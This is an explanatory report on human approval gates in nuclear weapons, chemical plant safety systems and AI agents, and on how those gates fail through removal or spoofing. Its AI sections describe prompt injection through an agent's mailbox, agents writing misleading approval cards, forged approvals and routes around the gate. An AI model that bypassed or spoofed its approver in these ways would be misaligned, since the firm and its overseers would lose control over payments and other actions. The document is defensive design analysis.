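# Protecting the human approval step in weapons, industrial control and AI agents from removal and spoofing

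## What an approval gate is and how it can fail

An approval gate is a point at which a system must stop until an authorised person agrees to a specific action. Such gates are used for arming nuclear weapons, changing the safety controls of chemical plants, making bank transfers and, more recently, many of the actions AI agents take. An agent here is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. Engineers often call the arrangement a "human in the loop". *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) defines the gate for agents as a mechanism that lets an action go ahead only after human approval. Most of the engineering goes into making sure the action cannot go ahead without that approval.

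A gate can fail by removal or by spoofing. In removal, the action runs without the system consulting the gate, because somebody switched the gate off, skipped it or routed the action around it. In spoofing, the system consults the gate but does not get a genuine approval of that action, because the display was false, the answer was forged or the person approved a different action. The two failures need largely different repairs, and fixing one does not fix the other. For example, a payment system must close every path around the approval screen and also make sure that the screen shows the correct amount.

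### Where the gate sits

In a nuclear weapon, the approval gate controls arming. The soldiers who guard and handle the weapon are not authorized to decide whether to use it, so a permissive action link, a coded lock in the weapon, blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The secret code serves as the approval, and the lock cannot identify who entered it.

A chemical plant's safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves, shuts the process down when pressure or temperature passes a limit. It does this without human approval because a person might respond too late. The approval gate applies when an engineer wants to reprogram that system or suspend one of its automatic shutdowns. Some plants guard this step with a physical key switch on the controller.

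Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, puts its approval gate in the programmer's window. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt for a command shows the command and a short description, and the programmer can approve it once, approve it and similar commands from then on, or refuse. The program around the model enforces these rules, and instructions to the model do not change them. The programmer can change them, or choose a mode that skips the prompts.

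### One payment in five steps

Suppose a small firm lets an agent read its mailbox and pay its bills, but the firm's bookkeeper must approve each payment. An invoice for 200 dollars arrives from a supplier the firm has paid many times. Payments are a standard case for an approval gate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts agent actions into three groups: those that run freely, such as searches; those that run with a notice and a chance to undo; and those that must wait for explicit approval, such as payments and deletions. The second group has no approval gate in the strict sense, because the agent acts before anyone reviews the action.

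The payment goes through five steps. The agent proposes it, a display describes it to the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper answers, a check verifies the answer, and a component with access to the bank account executes the payment. A single program may handle several of these steps, so a fault in it can affect several at once.

**Proposing.** The agent turns the invoice into a request with a payee, an account number and an amount. The agent runtime, the software that passes the model's requests to tools, should then send that request to the gate. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for checking every tool call at this point instead of trusting a broad credential that the agent received at the start. Removal here means that the request bypasses the gate. For example, the agent might also have a browser with a live banking session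 and no gate.

Sorting rules can have the same effect. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which software first blocks whatever is on a deny list, then runs whatever is on an allow list, and asks a person about the rest. A payment that matches an overly broad allow rule never reaches the bookkeeper. The first requirement is therefore that the system consult the gate on every path to the action.

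**Describing.** The bookkeeper sees a card with the supplier's name, the account and the sum. If the agent wrote the card, the bookkeeper is approving the agent's description of the payment, which may differ from the payment itself. The card could show 200 dollars when the request is for 2,000, or pair the supplier's name with a stranger's account number. An incomplete card is nearly as bad. A question about whether the agent may "use the payment tool" contains nothing false, but it leaves out the details the bookkeeper needs to judge the payment.

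The second requirement is that the display is true. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets three conditions for this: code outside the agent's influence must compute every element of the card from the actual request, different requests must produce different cards, and any explanation from the agent must appear in a region labeled as untrusted.

The bookkeeper answers by pressing "approve". Spoofing at this step means something other than the bookkeeper supplies the answer. A "yes" in a chat window is weak evidence of approval if the agent can write to the same chat, and so is a one-time passcode sent to a mailbox the agent can read. A system can also mistakenly treat silence as approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that when a user does not respond in time, the system should ask again, fall back on a safe default or abort. For a payment,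 the only default compatible with an approval gate is not to send the money.

The third requirement is therefore that only the person can answer, which is harder to ensure than it looks. Breckenridge and colleagues model a person, a computer under the agent's full control, and a remote service that must decide whether the person approved, where everything the person sends to the service passes through the computer. They prove that no protocol can work with these three parties alone. The service also needs a trusted entity beyond the agent's control, such as a separate device in the person's pocket, and that device must meet further conditions, notably that it can attest to the keys it generates. The assumption of a fully compromised computer is severe, and many failures require much less, but it keeps the design from depending on a guess about how capable the agent is.

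In the **checking** step, the gate must verify which request the answer was for, mostly using two tools from cryptography.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The US standards institute NIST describes a widely used family of methods for computing digests in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). According to NIST, any change to a message will almost certainly change its digest, and finding two messages with the same digest is beyond practical computation. For example, "Pay 200 dollars to account A" and "Pay 2,000 dollars to account A" have different digests.

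A digital signature shows who agreed to a piece of data. A private key, which stays on the bookkeeper's device, makes the signatures. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether a signature was made with that private key for that exact data. Seeing earlier signatures does not let an observer make a new one.

The fourth requirement is that an approval covers one exact action and can be used only once. The two tools together allow binding, which ties an approval to that action. The bookkeeper's device signs the digest of the payment request, and the check recomputes the digest from the request it receives. If anyone has altered the account number in the meantime, the signature no longer matches. The signature would still match if somebody submitted the same request again next week, so the approval also needs a unique number and an expiry time, and the gate must mark it as spent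 after use.

Payment law dealt with this problem before it arose for AI agents. Kodathala and colleagues point to European rules for remote payments, which tie the payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, require the bank to show both, and void the code if either changes. They also note that commonly used signing devices sign the data they receive without displaying what it represents. A payment can therefore carry a valid signature even if the bookkeeper never saw its real details, so an accurate display is a separate requirement.

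**Executing.** The last component sends the money. It can still make the earlier steps useless if it accepts a request with no approval attached (removal) or runs a version of the request that changed after the bookkeeper approved it (spoofing). A sound design gives only this component the bank credentials and has it execute the stored request that the bookkeeper approved, whatever the agent sends later.

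The firm can still lose its 200 dollars even if all of this machinery works. The invoice might be a forgery with the fraudster's account number on it. The card then shows that number correctly, the bookkeeper signs, and the money goes to the fraudster. *Agenra* (2026), a design for authorising agent actions, acknowledges a similar limit. Its check can follow the lookup rule correctly and still let the wrong address through if someone has tampered with the directory that supplies it.

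The remaining defence is for a person to compare the account with the one on last month's bill. This depends on the fifth requirement, that the person is paying attention, which a signature cannot ensure. The security organisation OWASP includes this problem in its list of agent risks, introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the entry as the abuse of user trust and authority bias to obtain unsafe approvals. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* retells an OWASP scenario that is nearly the same as the bookkeeper's case. A finance assistant receives a doctored supplier invoice and recommends urgent payment, and the manager approves it, relying on the assistant's explanation.

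### Insiders, bugs and agents

These failures can come from three sources. The first is an insider, a person who uses legitimate access to weaken or avoid the gate, whether or not they mean harm. An embezzler might add an account to the list of known suppliers, and a tired manager might exempt all payments under 500 dollars to get through the week. Breckenridge and colleagues also consider an approver who hands the job of approving to the agent, out of laziness or in order to blame the agent afterwards. If a gate must resist this approver as well as the agent, it cannot rely on any secret that the approver could pass on.

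An approval gate can fail because of a bug, without anyone intending it. Anthropic's documentation describes one, since fixed, in Claude Code's permission prompt. In older versions, pressing a certain key combination in the comment box on some prompts approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. The same keys now only close the box. The programmer was present and the prompt was genuine, but the program recorded much broader approval than the programmer had given.

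The newest source is the agent itself. It may pursue an aim its owner did not intend or make a mistake, but the best-documented route is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads in order to redirect it. This works because a language model receives its owner's request, its standing rules and the text of a stranger's email as one stream of input. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Ring-0 by Default* that the model cannot tell them apart, and that whatever it outputs runs with the user's full authority. The firm's agent finds its work in a mailbox that anyone can send text to. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a problem of borrowed authority, in which a stranger's text can use the bookkeeper's authority to make payments.

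With all three sources, it helps to ask who can write to each part of the gate. Strangers can write to the mailbox. If the agent can write to the card, the card is no more reliable than the agent's own claims. The same applies to the record that marks an approval as granted and the settings file that lists which payments need approval. The question also applies to the list of known suppliers, although few people would think of it as part of the gate. For passcodes and private keys, it also matters who can read them, since anyone who can read a passcode can enter it.

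### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for such checks since 1972. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined what the US Air Force would need to let people with different security clearances share the same computers. The malicious user, the report's term for someone who has legitimate access and can write programs on the machine, was a harder problem than external attackers, who were fairly familiar. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

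Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, set three conditions for the mechanism. First, it must be tamper-proof against changes made by hand as well as by program, because a check that its subject can alter guarantees nothing. Second, the system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same conditions. Third, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold.

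The report applied this standard to a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always in force. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Teams hired to break into such systems had succeeded in every case the panel knew of. Anderson was still unimpressed by the method, because a team's failure would have proved only that the state of the system was unknown.

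Li and colleagues apply the same three conditions to AI agents. A rule in the agent's instructions, such as "never pay without asking", meets none of them, because the model may not follow it, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with it. A check therefore has to sit outside the model, and even there it protects only the paths it covers. *Agenra* follows the older pattern closely. The agent may propose actions, but a monitor decides on them, and the agent may not change the policy or issue approvals.

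For an approval gate, the reference monitor mainly meets the requirement that the system always consult the gate. It also gives the other checks a base that the agent cannot alter. Anderson explicitly left three things outside the idea and assumed they were already in place: reliable identification of users, physical protection of the equipment and secure communication between the user and the machine. Much of the risk in the bookkeeper's case lies in those assumptions, since the gate has to verify that the answer came from the bookkeeper and that the bookkeeper saw the payment as it really was.

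## Coded locks and human control in weapons

The United States began building an approval step into its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. Many of the weapons were on bases in Europe, some assigned to allied forces, and control over them depended largely on guards and procedures. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, President John Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use them. The locks were then called "permissive links" and later "permissive action links".

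Kennedy's decision followed a study by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things such a lock might do: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political demand for American control, keep American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or battle, and make a weapon useless to a foreign power or organised group that seized it. Wiesner thought that existing measures already dealt in part with the deranged individual. He thought no lock then available could fully deal with seizure, because the weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tampered with it, and that needed more research.

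Under the proposal, most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened on a preset number. Bombs that were hard to refit would get a mechanical combination lock for the time being. Wiesner estimated that the broadest option, which Kennedy chose, would cost $23.4 million and be fully installed by August 1964.

The protection depended on who held the number. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, down to the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held it, the weapon was as ready for use as before but no better controlled. If a distant headquarters held it, the officer could not use the weapon alone, but a message had to arrive before anyone could use it. Some later combination locks allowed split codes, with two people each holding half of the number.

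Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has studied the locks from public documents, argues that they were mainly meant to deal with physical capture. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), he writes that the United States wanted to keep control of weapons held by its allies. It also wanted to station weapons near the West German border, where an invading army might overrun them or a desperate junior officer might use one. He concludes that the locks had nothing to do with American missile launch crews. Wiesner's list is somewhat broader, since it includes American forces in general, but Kennedy's order did leave out missiles in silos in the United States.

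*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, outlines the later equipment. Besides the coded lock, some weapons have a protection system that automatically damages or destroys critical components when it detects unauthorised access. Wiesner did not have this kind of device in 1962. Not every weapon has every feature, and the handbook does not list which features each weapon has.

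The codes, the locks' internal design and much about who holds the codes remain classified, so outsiders can know what a lock is for but cannot assess how well it would resist being bypassed.

### The two-person rule

A coded lock is of limited use against people whose job gives them access to the weapon. The two-person rule addresses these insiders by requiring at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised action by the other. They must both know the task, because someone who doesn't could watch a colleague sabotage it without noticing.

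Both people must also pass a screening programme that covers their medical fitness, personnel file and qualifications, and supervisors keep reviewing them afterwards. A separate Department of Defense directive bars people with Sigma 14 access, a class of access to sensitive nuclear information, from two-person teams that may have access to a weapon. This prevents the same person from having both that information and physical access to a weapon.

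The Air Force applies the same idea to launching the Minuteman, its silo-based missile. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that the two members of a crew must act together to send one "launch vote", and a launch takes votes from two separate crews. Other crews can also override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch. The arrangement guards against a single crew launching without an order or refusing a valid one.

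These controls do not apply to the president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons alone. The two-person rule applies to the people who handle the weapons and carry out orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's sole authority to a 1948 policy document, which later administrations have reaffirmed.

### Strong links and weak links

Codes and two-person rules do little against a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike, which could send stray electricity into a weapon's firing circuits. Under the US standard, the chance of a nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its enabling signals must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any credible accident.

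Designers enclose the parts critical for detonation in a barrier that blocks electrical energy. The weapon can work only if energy gets through this barrier, and a switch called the strong link controls the path. The switch lets energy through only when it receives one particular pattern of long and short pulses, chosen so that lightning or static electricity could not plausibly produce it. Any other pattern locks the switch in its safe position.

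Modern weapons need two independent strong links with different patterns. One pattern represents human intent. The weapon must not store it, so a person has to enter it. The other typically comes from sensors that recognise the expected flight path, such as a missile's climb out of the atmosphere and its return. If a flaw disables one strong link, the other still protects the weapon.

A hot enough fire would eventually destroy the barrier and the strong links. The weak link, a component the weapon needs in order to detonate, protects against this by failing at a fairly low level of heat or other stress. Designers try to place it beside the strong link so that both go through the same conditions. The weak link then fails first, which disables the weapon before the barrier gives way.

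The handbook classifies these links as safety devices and covers permissive action links separately, under "use control". A strong link can distinguish a deliberate act from a lightning strike. The coded lock, the guards and the two-person rule are meant to stop a deliberate act by an unauthorized person.

### "Always" and "never"

Under what people in the nuclear weapons field call the "always/never rule", a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The two demands conflict because every lock that could stop an unauthorised launch could also stop an authorised one. A code can go missing, a switch can jam, or an attack can destroy the headquarters that was to send the code.

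US definitions include both demands. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Some features only have to delay unauthorised use until guards can retake the weapon.

The military can measure "always" (weapons are used when validly ordered) more easily than "never" (they are not launched without authority or detonated by accident). The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) reports that US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, assigns a numerical probability to crews receiving a valid order and carrying out every step it requires. Exercises can supply data for that number. Unauthorised launches and accidental detonations are too rare for their frequency to be measured directly, so confidence in "never" has to come mostly from analysis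 and component tests. A commander who must justify a new lock can therefore measure the delay it causes but can only estimate its benefit.

### The disputed code of eight zeros

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, maintained that the technical locks on the Minuteman missiles had been a formality, because the code that unlocked them was 00000000 from 1962 to 1977. He said the Air Force worried more about obstacles to a timely launch than about an unintended one. His account is disputed.

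Press reports revived the story in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's reply that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) replied with passages from the Air Force's own documents. In the 1973 version of an unclassified technical manual, the code switches on the unlocking panel are set to eight zeros "under normal conditions". The launch checklist from that period has no step for entering any other code. Such a step appears in the 1978 checklist because Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, had replaced the panels in 1977. Blair also quotes the command's official history for 1977, according to which the launch control centers could launch independently until then, and ending this meant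 "removing the launch enable code" from them.

These documents make the denial hard to accept for the years before 1977. Some doubt remains, because "normal conditions" could mean a missile on standby, and the claim that the zeros stayed in place during a launch rests on the missing checklist step and the memories of Blair and other crew members. But the code's location matters more than its digits. The official history, as Blair quotes it, places the code inside the control center, so the crew could have unlocked the missiles without hearing from higher command even if the panel had held a random secret number.

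The disputed code also belonged to a different lock from the one in Kennedy's order. Bellovin notes that a permissive action link is part of the nuclear weapon itself, while the zeros were for a control on the missile that carries it. The story is therefore not evidence about the codes of the weapons in Europe. Blair accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of the 1962 order, but the order covered weapons sent to NATO commands, so it is hard to accuse the Air Force of more than that. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that more than a year after the order, officials were still putting off a decision on the Minuteman until they had a feasibility report.

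The change in 1977 came about because Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, and decided to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. That weakened the two-person rule, so the command needed a technical safeguard to compensate. From then on, the unlocking code arrived with the launch order, and crews could not launch the missiles without it. According to Blair, crews had already been sleeping on duty in breach of the rule. If so, both the two-person rule and the coded lock were weaker before 1977 than they looked on paper.

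The Department of Defense's handbook describes the same principle for today's forces. Crews of silo-based missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers all need a code from someone outside the crew. The drawback is that a crew cut off from its commanders cannot act, even on a genuine order. The Air Force therefore provides other routes for the order. Wiese notes that an airborne command post can launch Minuteman missiles if the crews on the ground are compromised.

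### Weapons with the gate in software

Most weapons have no coded lock of this kind. A modern drone may have cameras and software that can find, follow and strike a target. Whether it waits for a person's approval can depend on a setting or on the unit's orders. The US rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023.

The directive distinguishes weapons by what the operator has to do. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can step in and stop an attack. Only the semi-autonomous weapon has an approval gate. A supervisor can only veto an attack, so it goes ahead if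 the supervisor is distracted or loses contact.

For all these weapons, the directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several of its other requirements match parts of the bookkeeper's gate:

- **Interfaces** must be readily understandable to trained operators, make clear which actions the person performs and which the system performs, and give transparent feedback on the system's status. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
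- **Tamper protection** and cybersecurity must be appropriate to the harm that could follow from an unintended attack or from outsiders interfering with the system.
- **Limits** on time and area must match what the commander intended. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within them, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

The department must also test the weapons under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt, and test them again after changes. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need. The approval covers a type of weapon rather than a particular strike.

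The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a person to approve each strike either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy treats "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. It adds that a commander can exercise human judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping ambiguities from the 2012 version of the directive, including this phrase.

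Official statements can make the directive sound stricter than it is. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the news site NOTUS quotes a defense official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, that a person must authorise each target, the statement does not fit the directive, which defines weapons that need no such authorisation and provides a route to approve them.

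Some human approval steps exist only because the military chooses to have them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the defense company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If that rule rests on procedure or a software setting, someone could change it without altering the drone's hardware, whereas a coded lock inside a warhead is much harder to remove by order alone.

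Even a real approval can cover more than the operator had in mind. The directive lets an operator approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of target, such as "any tank of this model". Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched against an approved formation that aerial reconnaissance had detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the approval still covers each tank the drones find nearby. This is a binding problem, as with the bookkeeper's payment, except that a drone has to identify the approved tanks with its sensors, whereas a bank can compare account numbers.

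### The overdue update

The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defense secretary, to issue an updated directive within 90 days and review it every year. The 90-day deadline fell in early September.

No updated directive was publicly known by early December 2026. Just Security described the update as pending in late July. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, reported the timetable for a new military command for drones and robots but did not mention a new directive. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without releasing it. By law it must tell the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, but it could do so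 without publishing the text.

### Policies and mechanisms

In his 1962 order, Kennedy told officials to buy a kind of device, fit it to a defined set of weapons and bring him a schedule. The requirement for two independent strong links also specifies a mechanism, so an inspector can check a design for them. Much of the newer law and policy on AI and nuclear weapons states a principle without specifying a mechanism.

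Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The United States used stronger wording in its May 2026 national report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Neither text specifies a device or a test that would show whether a system complies.

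The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects these statements and similar ones from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. It found no agreed definitions, no agreed limits on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on enforcing the principle. A government could sincerely promise human control while its officers rely on an AI summary of an incoming attack without time to check the summary.

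Directive 3000.09 falls between the two kinds of rule. It requires interfaces, tamper protection and testing, but it mostly leaves the choice of mechanism to the military services and the reviewers. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more specific rules in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act, which it completed on 10 June 2026. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would need to have:

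- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to do it;
- a way to intervene or terminate an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The draft would also prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting in a separate bill, but the draft would not do so. For conventional weapons, it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The power to terminate an attack is again a veto, so even this draft would not require a person to approve each strike. The draft is still a committee text, and Congress could change it before passing a final act.

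Congress has so far relied more on requiring disclosure than on regulating weapon design. Under earlier acts, the department must report each year on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and it must notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive. These requirements can reveal that officials skipped a review, but they do not prevent officials from skipping one.

### When communications fail or time is short

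Mandatory human approval is hardest to justify when the approver cannot be reached. Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, and a drone that must wait for approval then cannot attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main expected benefit of autonomous weapons is that they can operate without reliable communications. Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and that can operate where radio control is jammed. A side whose drones turn back under jamming because they need approval is at a serious disadvantage against a side whose drones keep attacking.

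A ship facing many missiles at once may have only seconds to respond to each, too little time for a person to consider them one by one. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against such attacks from the special senior review, provided they select only materiel targets (equipment, not people). The operator can stop the system but does not approve each shot. US officials have also argued that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties because it can be more accurate. That depends on the weapon, and it does not in itself show that a final human check would make things worse.

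Human Rights Watch, however, regards human judgment as essential for complying with the laws of war. In the case of the scattered tanks, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target would be held responsible for an unlawful strike on a vehicle the drones chose later. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore to go to war. A human approval step also limits the damage from a fault, because a person can catch a target-recognition error that would otherwise affect every drone in a swarm.

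The value of human approval depends on what the approver can see. NOTUS reports that early in the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that had been labeled a military facility in data that was reportedly outdated. An approver who sees only the label would probably make the same mistake.

If a weapon may lose its connection, a person can approve the strike beforehand. According to Just Security, operators in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue to those targets after losing the radio signal. This keeps a real human approval step if the drone aborts when it can no longer match the approved target, area and time, and if those are narrow, because a person who gives a broader approval decides less.

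President Dwight Eisenhower gave much broader advance approval for using nuclear weapons. Between 1956 and 1960, according to Arms Control Today (2025), he approved secret instructions that authorised senior commanders to use them if an attack killed the president and vice president. This helped ensure that the weapons could always be used when needed, but it gave more people the power to use them and left those people to judge whether the conditions were met.

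The case for a gate therefore depends on which mistake is worse. For a system that shoots down incoming missiles, a late approval can kill everyone on the ship, while a wrong shot at an object in a cleared area may do little harm, so a veto is a reasonable compromise. For an attack on people, a missed opportunity may come again but a wrong strike is permanent, so a drone that loses contact should by default abandon any target that a person has not already approved. A mistaken nuclear launch would be far worse than a delayed one, so it is better to deal with unreliable communications by adding ways for a genuine order to arrive than by weakening the gate.

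## Physical switches and interlocks in industrial plants

The public record of failed safeguards is fuller for factories, chemical plants and hospitals than for nuclear forces, because accident insurers, government agencies and security companies publish what went wrong. Many safeguards at these sites are simple physical devices, such as a key switch on a cabinet or a switch on a machine door.

### The layers of a plant

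When a chemical reaction in a closed vessel gives off heat, the process control system, which runs the plant from minute to minute, adjusts the flow of cooling water. If the temperature keeps climbing, an alarm sounds, and an operator can add cooling or cut the supply of chemicals. If the temperature passes a set limit, the safety instrumented system closes the supply valve automatically. As a last resort, a relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes a spring. This valve has no software, so nobody can reprogram it remotely.

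The industrial security company Dragos describes the third of these layers, safety controllers, in *TRISIS Malware* (2017). These controllers work independently of normal process control, and they are usually connected to the equipment so that the control system cannot keep the process running when they act to stop it. Their designers would rather stop a process needlessly than let it continue dangerously. Even a loss of power can drive the outputs to a safe state.

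The plant's approval gates cover the steps that weaken this protection or undo a shutdown:

- **Changing the safety logic.** An engineer might want to raise the temperature limit because the plant has switched to a different product.
- **Overriding a trip.** A trip is an automatic shutdown. A technician who tests a temperature sensor while the plant is running has to suspend the trip that the sensor would otherwise cause.
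- **Restarting.** After a trip, somebody has to decide that the cause is gone. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires the plant to stay in its safe state until someone resets it, unless the design specifies otherwise.

### The key on the controller

Some safety controllers have a key switch that guards changes to the safety logic. In the "run" position, the controller carries out its safety program and blocks changes to it, which it accepts only in the "program" position. An engineer's computer can send a new program over the network at any time, but the controller will not load it until someone turns the key at the cabinet. A remote attacker therefore needs either a helper on site or a key already left in the "program" position.

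The switch does not show who turned the key, and it does not tie the permission to a particular change. If an engineer turns the key to correct one temperature limit, the controller may accept any other change until the key is turned back, from any computer that can reach it and satisfy its remaining checks. The key therefore lacks the binding described for the bookkeeper's payment, and the plant has to supply it by reviewing the change beforehand, restricting which computers can connect, and keeping the programming period short.

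For industrial controllers in general, an FBI (2026) alert issued at the end of July advises operators to keep key switches in the run position, use the program or remote position only while updating the device, and switch back immediately afterwards. It also advises them to check the project files before switching back, because run mode locks in whatever program is on the device, even if somebody has tampered with it.

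The alert covers software key switches as well as physical ones. A software switch can prevent careless changes, but it protects less against an intruder, who may be able to operate it over the same network used to reach the controller.

### Triton

In August 2017 the safety system of an oil and gas plant in the Middle East shut the plant down. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Protect your Industrial Control Systems' Safety Instrumented Systems* places the plant in Saudi Arabia. The owner investigated and found that an intruder had been trying to reprogram the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. The malware became known as Triton.

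*What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (Chemical Processing, 2018), by two industry analysts, describes the plant's lapses. The plant had connected its safety system to its control system, and the intruder went through the control system to reach the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. The workstation was connected to the safety system and the key switch was in the program position, neither of which should have been the case while the plant was running.

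This was a case of removal, since the interlock was already disengaged and nobody had to forge an approval or deceive an engineer. Dragos found that the attack did not depend on any inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products, and that the intruder could not have made arbitrary changes to the safety logic if the key had been in the run position. The analysts are slightly more cautious, and consider it very likely but not certain that the key alone would have stopped the attack. Plant staff can easily go on relying on an interlock after somebody has disengaged it.

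The intruder's purpose is less certain than the route. The analysts think the aim was probably to prevent a safe shutdown in an emergency, because anyone who only wanted to stop production could have done so more easily through the control system. Dragos did not claim to know what the effect would have been, but noted that causing physical damage would have required detailed knowledge of the plant and that other layers of protection would probably have limited the worst outcomes.

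The shutdown was partly luck. According to the FBI, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware 'will likely continue' threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector*, several controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware. The fail-safe design worked, since an unexplained fault led to a stop. But the controllers had detected only the fault, not the intrusion itself, so better-written malware might have stayed hidden for longer.

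Redundancy inside the controller would not necessarily have helped either. A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on each output, and it drops a processor that disagrees with the other two. This deals well with a random hardware fault in one processor, but if all three receive the same altered program, their outputs will match, which makes the alteration a common-cause failure.

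#### Repairs after Triton

Some recommended fixes make a disengaged interlock visible. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) advised plants to display an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is in program mode, and to remove the key and store it securely. The plant runs normally with the key in the wrong position, so without the alarm, someone who does not walk past the cabinet has no reason to suspect anything.

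Other repairs make the safety system harder to reach, and Dragos compares several network layouts. Many plants put the control and safety systems on one network, which saves wiring and lets operators see safety data on their usual screens, but also lets an intruder in the control system attack the safety system directly. A firewall that lets data out and blocks programming requests prevents this unless the firewall has a weakness. Plants with stricter separation use hardware that can pass data in only one direction, or a completely separate network.

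Separating the safety and control systems means losing some data sharing, and engineers must go to the safety workstation in person to make a change. These trips should be a small burden because plants reprogram their safety systems much less often than their control systems. In 2018, however, the analysts noted that the main safety standards, including IEC 61511, still allowed both systems to share a network.

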